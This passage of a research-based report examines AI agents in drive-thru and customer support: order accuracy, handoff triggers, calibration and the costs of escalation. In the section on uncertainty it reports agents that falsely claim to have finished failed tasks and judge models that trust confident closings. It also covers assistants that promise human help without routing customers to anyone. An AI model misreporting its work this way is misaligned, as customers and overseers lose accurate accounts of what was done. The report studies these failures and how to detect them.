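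The figures also allow a rough estimate of how many handoffs should have happened but didn't. The agent finished about 86 orders by itself, and about 16 of them were wrong. Some were kitchen mistakes that would have happened anyway, but customisations caused 62% of the wrong orders in the agents' lanes, and a crew member listening in could probably have caught many of these errors. In all, no employee had touched about three quarters of the wrong orders until the food was being prepared.

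Intouch Insight reports that 90.8% of orders were accurate at the agents' locations in 2026, up from 82.5% a year earlier. The 2026 figure matches 109 accurate orders out of 120, and no whole number of orders out of 92 or 77 gives 90.8%. It therefore seems to include the 28 visits on which people took the whole order, so it measures the restaurants' accuracy rather than the agents'. The increase amounts to 10 more accurate orders out of 120, which is just within the range that chance could produce. The main 2026 study averaged 89.3%, so customers at these locations were about as likely to get the right food as customers elsewhere.

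The shops have other limits. Shoppers in January 2025 always asked for a customisation, which may have made their orders harder than usual. But they ordered for one person, while families in a car order more items and talk over one another. Shoppers also noticed an intervention only if they heard it, so they would have missed remote workers and any crew member who quietly corrected the order on a screen.

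### Company figures beside outside counts

| Figure | Where it comes from | What it counts |
|---|---|---|
| About 20% of orders need a person | McDonald's, 2021, ten restaurants | Orders that a person has to take |
| Above 95% "non-intervention" | Presto, January 2023 | Restaurant staff only, though remote workers entered the orders |
| 98% "success rate" | Bojangles and Hi Auto, October 2026 | Unclear |
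| 90% of orders without human help | McDonald's franchisees, 2026 | Unclear whether partial help counts |
| Crew interventions down by half | Checkers and Rally's, 2026 | Orders that need the crew |
| 16–23% of orders that the agent starts | Intouch Insight, 2025 and 2026 | A member of staff whom the shopper hears |

The oldest company figure, McDonald's 20%, is close to what Intouch Insight found, and the newer ones are lower. Agents may have improved since the shoppers' visits, and a vendor with millions of orders can measure a rate far more precisely than a firm with 120 visits. But the vendor also chooses what counts as "success", which could mean that the agent finished the order, that the order reached the kitchen, or that the crew did not report a problem. None of these would show that the customer got the right food. In January 2025, 78% of the shoppers' orders at Bojangles were accurate,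 but that figure has a wide margin of error because it comes from 40 visits, and it also counts the kitchen's mistakes.

The definition matters at these volumes. Bo-Linda handles more than a million orders a week, so a 2% failure rate means about 20,000 orders a week, or about 40 per restaurant. If the crew stepped in on 16% of orders, the rate in the 2026 shops, each restaurant would have about 320 interventions a week.

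Another reason the halving of interventions at Checkers and Rally's is hard to interpret is that it could be a fall from 20% to 10% or from 4% to 2%. The crew may also be stepping in less readily, which would let more wrong orders through. A chain could show that its agent had improved by publishing the intervention rate together with the accuracy of orders completed without staff.

### What customers think of the agents

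Mystery shoppers' ratings varied widely by chain. In January 2025, 67% of the shoppers at Bojangles described ordering from the agent as easy and smooth, compared with 57% at Taco Bell and 23% at Wendy's. But satisfaction with the whole visit was 90% at Bojangles, where accuracy was lowest, and 93% at Wendy's, so easy ordering evidently does not make up for getting the wrong food.

In summer 2025, 34% of shoppers at locations with voice agents had to repeat part of their order, compared with 22% in the main study. In 2026, nearly 30% still had to. That year, 63% of shoppers found the agent easy to deal with and 21.7% found it difficult.

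Satisfaction was nevertheless higher where agents were working in 2025, at 97% against 91% in the main study. Intouch Insight suggested that speed and novelty explained this. The speed advantage seems doubtful, because service at the agents' locations was about 20 seconds faster than an average for all 13 chains, which included some slow chains without agents. When Intouch Insight compared visits at the same three chains in 2026, the average was 5 minutes 14 seconds with the agent and 5 minutes 15 seconds in the main study. Satisfaction was also similar by then, at 94.2% against 93.8%. Novelty may have worn off, although the drop from 97% amounts to only three or four shoppers.

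These ratings do not measure whether customers would choose an agent over a person, because Intouch Insight sent its shoppers to those lanes and paid for their food. Someone who dislikes talking to software, or who has an accent that the agent handles badly, might drive to another restaurant and never appear in the results. A better test would let customers choose between a lane with an agent and a lane with a person, or compare how often regular customers come back before and after a restaurant installs an agent.

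### Chains that keep people

Chick-fil-A has turned down voice agents and kept people taking orders, according to FOX 5 Atlanta's *Chick-fil-A takes a stand against fast-food drive-thru AI trend* (2026). In summer 2026, 98% of mystery shoppers there were satisfied, one point behind top-ranked Starbucks, even though Chick-fil-A was the slowest of the 13 chains, at 7 minutes 6 seconds per visit. In 2025, shoppers found an average of 2.7 cars ahead of them at Chick-fil-A, compared with 1.2 across all the chains, and Chick-fil-A was the fastest when Intouch Insight divided the total time by the number of cars.

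Human order-takers do not guarantee results like these. McDonald's scored 86% for satisfaction in summer 2025, a year after it had removed IBM's agent, and Dunkin' scored 87%. Friendliness seems to matter more than who takes the order. In 2026, 98.6% of shoppers who found the service friendly were satisfied, compared with 26.8% of those who did not. That gap may overstate the effect of friendliness, because a shopper who gets the wrong order after a long wait is likely to give low ratings for both friendliness and satisfaction.

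The Restaurant Business column argues for caution on similar grounds. It describes a person's greeting as one of the few chances a drive-thru has to be hospitable, and warns that replacing it could damage a chain's reputation when many Americans worry about losing jobs to AI. The column also acknowledges that an agent always suggests an extra item, which raises the average bill. The 2026 shops support the claim about suggestions. Shoppers heard one on 79.2% of visits to locations with agents, 20 points more than at the same chains in the main study.

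Rogelberg (2026), in *Yum! Brands executive pushes back against AI hate*, reports the view of Yum! Brands, which owns Taco Bell, that workers are more likely to stay because its agent has made their jobs easier. Taking fewer orders over the headset could well have that effect. Testing this would require a comparison with similar restaurants that have no agent, because restaurants that get one may differ from the rest in pay, management or local job markets. The comparison would also need to count how often the crew at each restaurant still has to step in, since a worker who must listen to every order in case the agent fails still has to pay attention to the headset.

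## What should trigger a handoff?

A drive-thru crew member can listen to an order and decide when to cut in. Most support calls and chats have nobody monitoring them, so the deployer has to choose in advance which events bring in a person. Deployers mostly choose from seven triggers. The customer may ask for a person, make a request the agent cannot handle, get nowhere after several attempts, or become angry. The agent may have low confidence in its answer, or may lack the authority to decide on the subject or the amount of money involved. A staff member may also step in unprompted.

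Software can detect these events in three ways. A rule is ordinary code that checks a fact, such as whether a refund exceeds $100. A classifier is a model that sorts messages into fixed categories. An LLM judge is a second language model that reads the conversation and gives a verdict. Rules are cheap to run and give the same result every time, but they cover only the cases a programmer thought of. A judge can handle unexpected wording, but it costs more and may give different verdicts on the same conversation.

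### The customer asks for a person

A customer's request for a human can trigger a handoff as early as the first message. A keyword rule catches "representative", but it also fires on "I already spoke to a representative" and misses "isn't there anyone who can sort this out?" A language model handles such phrasing better. On the phone, both methods depend on accurate speech recognition.

Detecting a request for a person does not guarantee a handoff. *From Monolithic Blending to Agentic Orchestration* (Zhao, Wang and colleagues, 2026) describes how Airbnb rebuilt its support assistant. In the old version, one model both chose what to do and wrote the reply, so it could tell a customer that a person would help without routing them to anyone. In the new version, one model decides whether to call a separate handoff tool, and a smaller model, which cannot start a handoff, writes the reply.

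Airbnb tested the change on about 2,700 users, half of whom kept the old assistant. Offers to connect the customer to a person fell from 9.6% to 2.5% of replies, and replies that routed a customer to staff on request fell from 5.6% to 3.1%. But the rate of actual handoffs barely changed, from 8.6% to 8.2%, so the old assistant had apparently been offering handoffs far more often than customers needed them. With groups this small, the test could have missed a real change of a percentage point or two in the handoff rate.

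Customers who have learned that saying "agent" gets them to a person may say it before describing a problem the AI could solve. Some deployers therefore set conditions on handoffs. *Evidence-in-the-Loop* (Wu, Li and colleagues, 2026) describes a support bot that acts on a cue for a handoff only if the state of the conversation also qualifies. Code enforces this rule, so the model cannot override it. But a firm can use the same mechanism to make staff hard to reach, for instance by ignoring requests for a person until the AI has failed three times. To detect this, a deployer can count how many customers who asked for a person reached one, and how many messages it took.

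Benchmarks may push agents in the same direction. The telecom instructions in τ²-Bench allow a transfer only when the request is beyond the agent's powers, which, read literally, excludes a customer who simply prefers a person. Bogavelli and colleagues script some of their simulated callers to refuse a transfer and ask the agent to handle the problem itself. This tests whether an agent can manage without staff, but provides little evidence of how it treats a customer who wants a person.

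### The request is out of scope or changes midway

An agent can detect an out-of-scope request by comparing it with the list of things it can do, but this often fails when the request matches nothing on the list. In *ShopEase*, Tiwari and Kumar (2026) tested six ways of sorting 2,632 customer queries into five policy categories, such as refunds and shipping, or a sixth called "unknown". The best method sorted 85.4% correctly, and the unknown queries were the main source of errors. A likely reason is that a similarity search always returns the closest document, even if it isn't a close match. A question about gift cards might retrieve the refund policy, and the agent would then answer from the wrong rules.

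The agent can also hand over a request that it could have completed. *Agentic Context Management for Multi-Turn Human-AI Conversations* (2026) classified 11 failures that GPT-5-mini made on simulated telecom tasks. One was a premature transfer, and in four the agent never tried the right fix. Eleven failures are too few to estimate how common either problem is.

A check on the opening message alone would miss many difficult requests. Chen and colleagues built a router that looks for requests with several dependent actions, conflicting conditions or a fallback plan. Some of these conflicts were present in the first message, but more often they emerged later, when the firm's records came back or the customer revised the request before the agent had acted. In the main retail test, the router flagged only requests that Chen and colleagues had already classed as conflicted. The router sends these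 requests to stricter checks by the agent itself, but a deployer could send them to staff instead.

Contradictions seem especially hard for agents to act on. *Auditing Escalation Reliability in Healthcare LLM Agents* (2026) tested open-weight models (which anyone can download and run) on 400 simulated episodes of healthcare administration. Some episodes were clean, while in others information was missing, out of date or contradictory, or a risk appeared late. The models did well on the clean episodes but often failed to escalate the altered ones. When information was contradictory, some answered as if there were no contradiction, and others hedged instead of escalating. The models handled out-of-date summaries far better.

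### The conversation stops making progress

*Agentic Metacognition* (Xu, 2025) proposes a monitoring program that hands over when an agent repeats the same tool call with the same inputs, for example three times, or when a task takes unusually long. The design is sensible, but the paper's test is not evidence that it works. The success rate rose from 75.8% of 512 runs without the monitor to 83.6% of 517 runs with it, but the monitor made only three handoffs, which cannot explain 39 fewer failures. The runs also took less than a fifth of a millisecond on average, too short for a language model to have done any work.

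Wu and colleagues let the model choose whether to ask a clarifying question, but they use counters in the code to limit how many it can ask.

A trigger that counts unhelpful turns always fires late, because the customer must experience several of them first. In simulations by Bogavelli and colleagues, callers hang up after five unhelpful turns in a row. If real customers are similarly patient, a handoff after three such turns would come two turns before they hang up.

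A counter that only detects exact repeats misses customers who rephrase their request, and on the phone, speech recognition may garble the same request differently each time. The counter may also trigger a needless handoff when a customer repeats something only because noise drowned out the agent's reply. Customers can repeat themselves on purpose to reach a person, but that takes more patience than saying "agent". A firm can delay the handoff by having the agent ask a new question each time, which makes a stuck conversation seem to be progressing.

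### Turning a written policy into a test

A rule such as "hand over after three failed attempts" is hard to apply to real conversations. *SCOPE* (Mazza and Levi, 2026) shows how to turn such a policy into a program. Under its example policy, a handoff is warranted when the customer has raised the same unresolved request at least three times. Rephrasing the request or complaining that it is still unresolved counts as raising it again, but a message that adds a new condition, a different question or information that changes the situation does not.

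The program first uses a language model to classify whether the whole conversation warranted a handoff. It then gives the model only the agent's final reply to classify whether that reply made a handoff. Ordinary code compares the two results, and the agent passes if they match. Mazza and Levi tested their programs on 286 conversations, about half of which contained a wrong decision.

| | The reply hands over | The reply does not hand over |
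|---|---|---|
| Handoff warranted | 74 (correct) | 69 (missed handoff) |
| Handoff not warranted | 70 (needless handoff) | 73 (correct) |

To write the second check, a deployer must define a handoff. In the example program, opening a ticket for a specialist or telling the customer that a person will be in touch counts as a handoff, but giving out a phone number does not. The bank agent that refers callers to a published number therefore has not handed them over.

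The first check is harder. In one test conversation, a customer asks for a refund on a blender that never arrived, then checks the tracking page, learns that someone signed for the parcel, and asks again. After asking the neighbours, the customer asks a third time. An early version of the program counted three requests and called for a handoff. This was wrong under the policy, because the second message turned a late parcel into a disputed delivery and so doesn't count toward the three. A deployer might still decide that the policy is wrong, since a disputed delivery is a good reason to involve a person and a customer who keeps supplying new details may never reach three. The test can't show whether the policy is right, only whether the agent follows it.

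The table shows how often each method gave the right verdict with three inexpensive models. Guessing would score about 50%.

| Method | GPT-5.4 nano | GPT-5.4 mini | Gemini 3.5 Flash |
|---|---|---|---|
| The model gets the whole policy at once | 56% | 66% | 69% |
| Software rewrites the instructions first (best of two methods) | 61% | 65% | 86% |
| AFlow, an earlier tool for building workflows | 86% | 92% | 87% |
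| SCOPE | 82% | 89% | 95% |

Splitting the policy into small questions helped the weaker models most. AFlow beat SCOPE on two of the three, possibly because it could let the models reason in writing before answering. Larger reasoning models also did well when given the whole policy. GPT-5.5 scored 89% and Gemini 3.1 Pro scored 78%. DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash, a cheap open-weight model, reached 91% running the SCOPE program. Mazza and Levi estimate that running the program on a model at that price costs about 46 times less than Gemini 3.1 Pro, so a firm could afford to check every conversation.

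A single accuracy figure does not separate missed handoffs from needless ones. It can also hide mistakes, because if the program gets both checks wrong on the same conversation, the errors cancel and the verdict is right. A deployer should record the result of each check separately and review samples of both.

### The agent is unsure

Low confidence is the only one of these signals that could stop a wrong answer before it reaches the customer, but it works only if the agent's confidence is lower when its answer is likely to be wrong.

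*Act or Escalate?* (DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju, 2026) tested whether models can do this. Eight models made predictions, such as whether a hotel guest would cancel or a lender would approve a loan, and chose each time whether to act on the prediction or pass the case to a person. The researchers told the models how accurate a simple statistical prediction would be in only some runs. By comparing how often a model escalated with and without this figure, they could infer the model's implicit estimate of its own accuracy.

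The models overestimated their accuracy in 201 of 304 comparisons. GPT-5-mini looked well calibrated on average, with an implied accuracy of 80% and an actual accuracy of 78%. But it underestimated its accuracy by 38 points on one set of loan cases and overestimated it by 27 points on one set of online comments. The handoff trigger can therefore misfire on particular kinds of request even when a model's average calibration looks good.

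The models also differed in how much doubt they would tolerate. GPT-5-mini escalated half the time when its accuracy was about 53%, while GPT-5-nano, from the same family, did so at about 91%. A deployer that changes models could see its handoff rate jump without having edited its policy. (Where the cut-off ought to be is a question of costs, which the next section takes up.)

When DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju told GPT-5-mini that a wrong answer was four times as bad as escalating, and let it reason for longer, its share of correct choices between acting and escalating rose from 65% to 87%. They also trained a small model, Qwen3.5-9B, to work through this kind of tradeoff step by step. It then chose correctly almost every time when they gave it an accuracy figure, but only about 84% of the time without one, because it made one up. These models were much better at applying a rule to an estimate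 than at producing the estimate. That suggests having the deployer measure how often the agent is wrong on each type of request and give the agent those figures.

Simply telling a model to pay attention to its uncertainty is less promising, because *Auditing Escalation Reliability in Healthcare LLM Agents* found that such instructions could backfire.

Agents sometimes claim to have completed a task when they have failed. *From Confident Closing to Silent Failure* (Advani, 2026) analysed 9,876 runs on τ²-Bench by models from eight families, including Claude Opus 4.5 and GPT-5.2. Of the 1,730 failed runs, 36% ended with the agent claiming success. In another 44%, the agent admitted it could not finish, handed over, or was still asking for permission to go ahead, and the rest were unclear. Runs with false claims of success made up nearly half of the failures in the airline and retail tasks but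 only 3% in the telecom tasks, where the simulated customer could check the result independently.

A second model did not reliably catch these false claims. Advani tested five judge models with several sets of instructions, on a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1.0 is perfect. None scored above 0.65, because the judges tended to treat a confident closing message as proof of success. The judges included GPT-4o and Claude Sonnet 4.5, and newer models may do better. A simple classifier that counts words and word pairs scored 0.83 and ran thousands of times faster. A deployer can also check the agent's claim against the company's own database, which does not depend on how confident the agent sounds.

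### The customer is angry

Software can look for anger in a customer's words or, on the phone, in the voice, but its readings are unreliable. In *Helping Customers in Distress*, Atreya, Wagner and colleagues (2026) compared GPT-4.1's yes-or-no ratings for a fraud-reporting agent at the British bank NatWest with ratings by the bank's experts. The model and the experts agreed in 79–92% of cases on points such as factual accuracy and compliance, but in only about 60% on empathy and frustration, where random ratings would agree half the time.

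Anger also seems to prompt agents to hand over calls that do not need it. In *VAmoS Part Deux*, Meyer, Shayegan and colleagues (2026) tested 14 voice agents on calls to a fictional electricity company from simulated callers, some calm and others impatient and forceful. None of the tasks required a transfer, and the angry callers were not instructed to ask for one, but the agents transferred 7.6% of angry calls and 4.1% of calm ones. The angry calls were no harder for the agents, which completed 30.4% of them and 27.8% of the calm ones. The two groups of callers had different tasks, so the comparison is only approximate.

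Missed handoffs are probably the bigger problem. *τ-Emotion-Bench* (2026), which tests agents with emotional customers, found that most failures came from mistakes in carrying out the task, and fewer came from handling the customer's emotions poorly. An agent that botches a refund fails polite customers too, and they may never set off the trigger. The customer on the fundraising platform, for example, thanked the agent before giving it the lowest score.

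When a failure makes a customer angry, a handoff triggered by that anger comes late, and Wang and colleagues found that takeovers at that stage repair less. The trigger is also easy to game, because customers can learn that shouting gets them a person. A deployer that relies on it serves rude customers faster than patient ones.

### The subject or the sum is one the agent may not decide

Limits on money are the easiest trigger to enforce, because code can check the amount. The refund tool blocks anything above the limit and starts a handoff, whatever the model has concluded. The electricity-company test is evidence that such barriers hold. Its tools blocked access to an account until the caller passed an identity check, and the agents kept to that restriction on 99.0% of calls, although they made the right changes to the account on only 54.8%.

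A customer can get around a refund limit by splitting a request into smaller ones, unless the rule adds up refunds over a period. A firm can also set the limit so low that staff handle every refund request, or so high that the rule never triggers a handoff.

Subjects such as allergies, bereavement, fraud and self-harm are harder to detect because customers often do not name them. Someone with an allergy may just ask whether the sauce contains peanuts. A rule that looks for the word "died" will flag some bereaved customers, but also customers whose phones have died.

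Airbnb uses separate detectors for safety-sensitive messages and sends these messages to staff regardless of its main model's output. It sets the safety detector to catch as many cases as possible and accepts more false alarms. Staff also review flagged conversations afterwards and contact customers, so customers can still get a response after a missed handoff. Zhao and colleagues note that a guest who has trouble getting into a property may need a person even when a help article covers the problem, so having an answer is not always a good reason for the AI agent to keep the conversation.

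At NatWest, a separate model flags customers who want to end the chat or who show signs of vulnerability, and directs them to other help, such as a specialist team's phone line. In tests, it detected more than 90% of the cases that needed a handoff (recall), and more than 90% of its alarms were right (precision). Atreya and colleagues used set trigger phrases in these tests, and real customers are less predictable.

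Precision also falls when the cases are rare. Most of Airbnb's sensitive categories appear in fewer than one message in a thousand. Suppose 100 of 100,000 messages need a person. A detector that catches 90 of them and raises a false alarm on 1% of the others produces 999 false alarms, so only about one alarm in twelve is real. Checking eleven false alarms to find one real case is clearly worthwhile for threats of self-harm. For a request to discuss a relative's account, a deployer might prefer the agent to ask a question first. Some customers will also falsely claim fraud or an allergy to skip the queue. Refusing to believe such claims would put honest customers at risk, so the deployer has to accept that some people will skip the queue this way.

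### A staff member steps in

A person watching the conversation can notice problems that nobody wrote a rule for. On Taobao, workers took over some chats before the software flagged anything. This trigger is least reliable when workers are busiest.

Staff can also intervene too soon. *HAS-Bench* (2026) examined 13 coding and research tasks that succeeded under one arrangement of human participation and failed under another. An LLM judge attributed seven of the failures to people stepping in too early, six to redundant or distracting input, and none to misleading information. Customer service may differ because staff who take over a chat usually finish it, while the people in these tasks were helping an agent that kept working.

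### How benchmarks score the decision

Some benchmarks now count a correct transfer as a success. *From Transcripts to AI Agents* (2026) reports "coverage", the share of calls the agent can handle alone, separately from "rejection accuracy", which measures whether it transfers the calls it should. An agent that kept every call would score well on coverage but badly on rejection accuracy.

*Evaluating LLMs as Agentic Workflow Executors in Real-World Customer Support Skills* (Laskar, Singh et al., 2026) tested 17 models on 500 scenarios built from about 350,000 real support calls. To pass, a model had to follow the procedure, claim only actions it had taken, and either solve the problem, transfer the customer appropriately or correctly treat the request as out of scope. GPT-5.4 had the highest pass rate, at 45% averaged over five LLM judges. On the same conversations, the strictest judge passed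 34% and the most lenient passed 59%. The judges' agreement averaged 0.52 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect.

GPT-5.4 passed the automatic checks in 90.6% of its conversations, but those checks could not determine whether a transfer was appropriate. They covered matters such as whether the model had called the required tools and whether the conversation had ended. Judges had to assess the transfers, so a vendor's score for transfer decisions depends partly on which judge it chose.

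Checking only the final state of the database can also let an unnecessary transfer pass. When the records should stay unchanged, an agent that immediately transfers the customer matches the target. The grading rules in *MemComposer* count this as a fake pass if the agent should have resolved the problem itself.

A handoff can be needless by the standard of what an agent should be able to do, but not by the standard of what it can do. In the electricity-company test, a good enough agent could have resolved every call, so every transfer was needless by the first standard. But the agents failed 71% of the calls, so many of the customers they transferred were probably better off. Judged by what they could do, the agents handed over far too rarely. Callers could not make up for this by asking for help, because they often did not know that the agent had failed. The agent had failed in 54% of the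 2,072 calls that the simulated caller considered successful.

### The triggers compared

| Trigger | Signal | When it fires | Main error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Customer asks for a person | Words, read by a rule or a language model | As early as the first message | The firm delays or ignores the request |
| Out of scope, or changes midway | No match with the agent's tasks, or conflicting conditions | At the first message, or once records or revisions reveal a conflict | The agent matches the request to the wrong policy and answers anyway |
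| No progress | A count of repeated requests, tool calls or questions | Late, after several failures | The count misses rephrased requests, or the customer leaves first |
| Agent is unsure | Stated confidence, or the model's own choice to hand over | Before the wrong answer, if it works | The agent is confidently wrong |
| Customer is angry | Wording or tone, read by a classifier or LLM judge | Late, usually after a failure | Polite customers with unsolved problems go unnoticed |
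| Sum above a limit | An amount, checked by code | Before the agent acts | Customers split one request into several |
| Sensitive subject | Topic, read by a dedicated detector | As soon as the customer mentions it | Many false alarms, because real cases are rare |
| Staff step in | A worker's own judgement | At any point | Busy workers miss the problem, or step in too soon |

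## How unsure should an agent be before it hands over?

An agent should hand a conversation over when the expected loss from the mistakes this would prevent is greater than the cost of the handoff, or (a − h)L > c. Here a is the chance that the agent gets the conversation wrong, h is the chance that a member of staff would, L is the loss from a mistake, and c is the extra cost of a handoff, including staff time and the customer's wait.

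If the agent keeps the conversation, the expected cost is a × L. If it hands over, the expected cost is h × L + c. Handing over is therefore cheaper when:

a − h > c / L

Suppose a handoff costs $4 and staff get 3% of conversations wrong. One customer asks when a parcel will arrive, and a wrong date would cost the firm $40 in repeat calls, credits and lost business. The handoff costs 10% of that loss, so the agent should hand over if its chance of error is above 13%, which is the 10% plus the staff error rate. Another customer wants to change a flight, and cancelling the wrong booking would cost $600. The handoff now costs about 0.7% of the loss, so the cut-off falls to about 3.7%.

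DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju prove a simpler version in which the person is always right, so h is zero. For the flight change, the cut-off is then 0.7%. An agent that is wrong 2% of the time would pass its conversations to staff who are wrong 3% of the time, and the firm would pay $4 each time for a slightly worse result.

### Why one error target is wrong

A single rule of handing over whenever the chance of error is above 5% leads to the wrong choice in both of these conversations.

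| Conversation | Agent's chance of error | Expected cost if kept | Expected cost if handed over | What the 5% rule does |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Delivery date, L = $40 | 8% | $3.20 | $5.20 | Hands over |
| Flight change, L = $600 | 4.5% | $27.00 | $22.00 | Keeps |

A target for the average error rate is worse still. If an agent keeps 900 conversations that each have a 1% chance of error and 100 that each have a 30% chance, its average is 3.9%. It meets a 5% target even though it gets about 30 of those 100 wrong.

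Handoffs also cause more delay at busy times of day. When many customers are already waiting, a new one waits longer and also delays the people who join the queue later. Saketos, Réveillard and colleagues (2026), in *To Defer or Not to Defer?*, prove that the best cut-off changes with the queue, because each handoff adds to these delays as well as using staff time. *Queue & AI* (2026) reaches a similar result for workers who check AI drafts.

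If a long queue raises c from $4 to $10, the cut-off rises from 13% to 28% for the delivery question, but only from 3.7% to 4.7% for the flight change. So at busy times the agent should keep many more of the delivery questions but hand over nearly as many flight changes as before.

In *Complementary computing*, Horvitz and Paek (2007) developed a rule like this for Microsoft's internal directory line, where callers said a colleague's name and software tried to connect them. They used logs of about 60,000 calls to predict, at each step, how the call would end and how long it would take. Their rule transferred a caller as soon as waiting for an operator was likely to be quicker than continuing with the software. In simulations with no queue, it immediately transferred every caller who had asked for an operator later in the original call. It transferred fewer callers as the wait grew. Horvitz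 and Paek counted only the caller's time and assumed that operators were always right.

### The reject option and learning to defer

The cost rule comes from work on pattern recognition, where a machine might refuse to classify an unclear case. Chow's *On optimum recognition error and reject tradeoff* (1970) gives the best rule for refusing and describes how errors fall as refusals rise. If a refusal is one-fifth as bad as a mistake, the machine should refuse whenever its best guess has less than an 80% chance of being right.

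Engineers often plot this trade-off as a curve of errors against the share of cases the machine refuses or keeps. Suppose an agent takes 1,000 conversations, and its chance of error across them is spread evenly between 0% and 30%. Suppose also that staff get 3% of the conversations they handle wrong, and that each handoff costs $4. The table shows what happens as the agent hands over the most doubtful third of conversations, then the next third, then the last.

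| Third handed over | Agent errors avoided | Staff errors added | Cost per error prevented |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chance of error 20–30% | 83 | 10 | $18 |
| Chance of error 10–20% | 50 | 10 | $33 |
| Chance of error 0–10% | 17 | 10 | $200 |

Handing over the last third wastes money when a mistake costs $40, but is worth it on average when a mistake costs $600. *Cost of postselection in decision theory* (2015) explains the diminishing returns with Chow's result that the slope of the curve at any point equals the cut-off. If the agent lowers its cut-off slightly from 10%, each extra conversation it hands over would have had about a 10% chance of an agent error, so ten more handoffs avoid about one error.

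In *Pinocchio* (2026), a separately trained model estimated whether each language model answer was right, and the system automatically sent out the 35–43% it rated most reliable. Most queries would still have gone to people. The answers sent out were 88–90% accurate and contained only 9% of all the errors, which implies that the language models got roughly half of all queries wrong. An error rate of 10–12% in the automatic answers might be acceptable for delivery dates, but it would be far too high for flight changes.

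Chow's rule doesn't account for who takes the refused case. Research on "learning to defer" adds that person's mistakes to the calculation. *Principled Approaches for Learning to Defer with Multiple Experts* (2023) suggests a fixed penalty for deferring plus another if the expert is wrong, which matches the c and h × L above. Mozannar and Sontag (2020), in *Consistent Estimators for Learning to Defer to an Expert*, use samples of the expert's decisions to train one function that makes a prediction and another that chooses between that prediction and the expert.

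The decision to hand over should also depend on how often staff get that kind of task wrong, because they are better at some tasks than others. Suppose the agent has a 10% chance of error on both fee calculations and disputed deliveries, a mistake costs $100 and a handoff costs $4. If staff get 12% of the calculations wrong but only 2% of the disputes, the agent should keep the calculations and hand over the disputes, although it is equally unsure about both. *Sample Efficient Learning of Predictors that Complement Humans* (Charusaie, Mozannar and colleagues, 2022) goes further and trains the model to do well where people are weak rather than on average.

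Most deployers buy their model from a vendor and cannot retrain it this way. They can still set different cut-offs for different kinds of request if they have measured how often staff get each kind wrong.

### What inflated confidence does

The cost rule needs the agent's real chance of error, but software usually has only a confidence score. Researchers often measure calibration, or how well confidence matches accuracy, with the expected calibration error. They group answers by confidence, find the gap in each group between the average confidence and the share of right answers, and average the gaps, weighted by group size.

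A confidence score can have a low calibration error and still not help decide which conversations to hand over. *Uncertainty Quantification for LLM Agents* (2026) points out that a constant score can be perfectly calibrated. For example, an agent that is right 80% of the time and reports 80% confidence in every conversation has no calibration error, but its score doesn't distinguish the conversations it gets right from the ones it gets wrong.

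If an agent overstates its accuracy by 10 percentage points, the real cut-off for the flight change rises from 3.7% to 13.7%. The agent would then keep a conversation with a 13% chance of error, at an expected cost of $78, when a handoff would cost $22. For the delivery question, the cut-off rises from 13% to 23%, and the firm can lose at most $4 on one conversation.

Raghu, Pandey and Pandey (2026), in *Proper Scoring Rules for Agentic Uncertainty Quantification*, tested Gemma 4 31B, an open-weight Google model, on 201 runs of *τ²-Bench*. The model's stated confidence was mostly around 90%, 95% or 100%, and it predicted success far worse than giving the average success rate every time. Raghu and colleagues then recalibrated the scores, using past results to convert stated confidence into a more realistic probability. The new scores were barely better than always giving the average, because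 recalibration corrected the scale but did not make the model better at telling its successes from its failures.

Other tests found the same weakness. *Uncertainty Quantification in LLM Agents* (Oh, Park and colleagues, 2026) used agents' stated confidence to predict which *τ²-Bench* retail and telecom tasks they would complete. The predictions scored between 0.52 and 0.69 for GPT-4.1 and Kimi-K2.5, where 0.5 is chance and 1.0 is perfect. In *Agentic Uncertainty Reveals Agentic Overconfidence* (2026), GPT-5.2-Codex, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.5 gave similarly high confidence to their successes and failures on 100 difficult coding tasks. Newer models may do better, and coding differs from customer service, but a deployer shouldn't assume that a stronger model gives a usable confidence score.

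A model's confidence can also become less reliable during a conversation. Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Confidence Should Be Calibrated More Than One Turn Deep*, asked a small model, Llama 3.1 8B, factual questions and then tried to talk it out of its answers. Calibration error rose by 10 to 20 points on the three sets of questions. In 23.7% of the conversations where the model became more confident, it had switched from a right answer to a wrong one. Customers who dispute a charge also push back, so a deployer should measure calibration on later turns as well as the first reply.

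Some ways of measuring confidence work better than asking the model how sure it is. *LoMASA* (2026) describes a sales assistant that chooses from a fixed list of options. The probability the model assigned to its choice had a calibration error of 1.6 points, compared with 12.5 points for its stated confidence. But many commercial models don't provide these probabilities. *Pinocchio* uses a separate model that doesn't depend on the agent's own claims. For some answers in which the agent had reported 100% confidence, the separate model estimated less than a 1% chance of being right, and all of those answers were wrong.

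Sometimes the agent is unsure only because the customer has left something out. *Uncertainty Decomposition for Clarification Seeking in LLM Agents* (Matsnev, 2026) has the model give one score for whether the request is clear and another for whether its next action is right. If the request is unclear, the agent asks a question. Suppose asking "which order?" costs 30 cents of the customer's time and cuts the chance of a $40 mistake from 20% to 5%. The expected cost is then $2.30, compared with $5.20 for a handoff and $8 for guessing.

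### Extra checks before irreversible actions

An agent can also check its own work before it acts. If a check costs k and lowers the chance of error from a to b, it is worth doing when (a − b) × L > k, where L is the loss from an error. Checks are therefore most valuable before actions that are hard to undo, such as cancelling a booking.

Chen and colleagues' router sends conflicted requests to a stricter path, where the conversation stays until it ends. On this path, the model re-examines every change to the firm's records before making it, with more time to reason where the vendor allows that. It can then make the change, correct it, ask the customer a question or drop the change.

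In one test, a customer wanted to remove a checked bag, which the airline's rules didn't allow, and switch to a nonstop flight. The ordinary agent explained the rule but never changed the flight, while the agent with the stricter path changed it.

Chen and colleagues ran 114 retail and 50 airline tasks from *τ²-Bench* four times each and counted a task as passed if at least three runs succeeded. Beforehand, a model used transcripts from the ordinary agent to identify the tasks with conflicting or linked demands. The table shows how many tasks passed before and after the change. The figures for routine tasks are the totals minus the conflicted tasks.

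| Agent (and simulated customer) | Conflicted tasks | Routine tasks |
|---|---|---|
| Retail: Gemini 3.5 (Gemini 2.5) | 37 → 45 of 61 | 30 → 29 of 53 |
| Retail: GPT-5.5 (Gemini 2.5) | 48 → 53 of 61 | 48 → 36 of 53 |
| Retail: Gemini 3.5 (Gemini 3.5) | 41 → 45 of 61 | 48 → 48 of 53 |
| Airline: Gemini 3.5 (Gemini 2.5) | 9 → 13 of 20 | 25 → 26 of 30 |
| Airline: GPT-5.5 (Gemini 2.5) | 11 → 13 of 20 | 26 → 29 of 30 |

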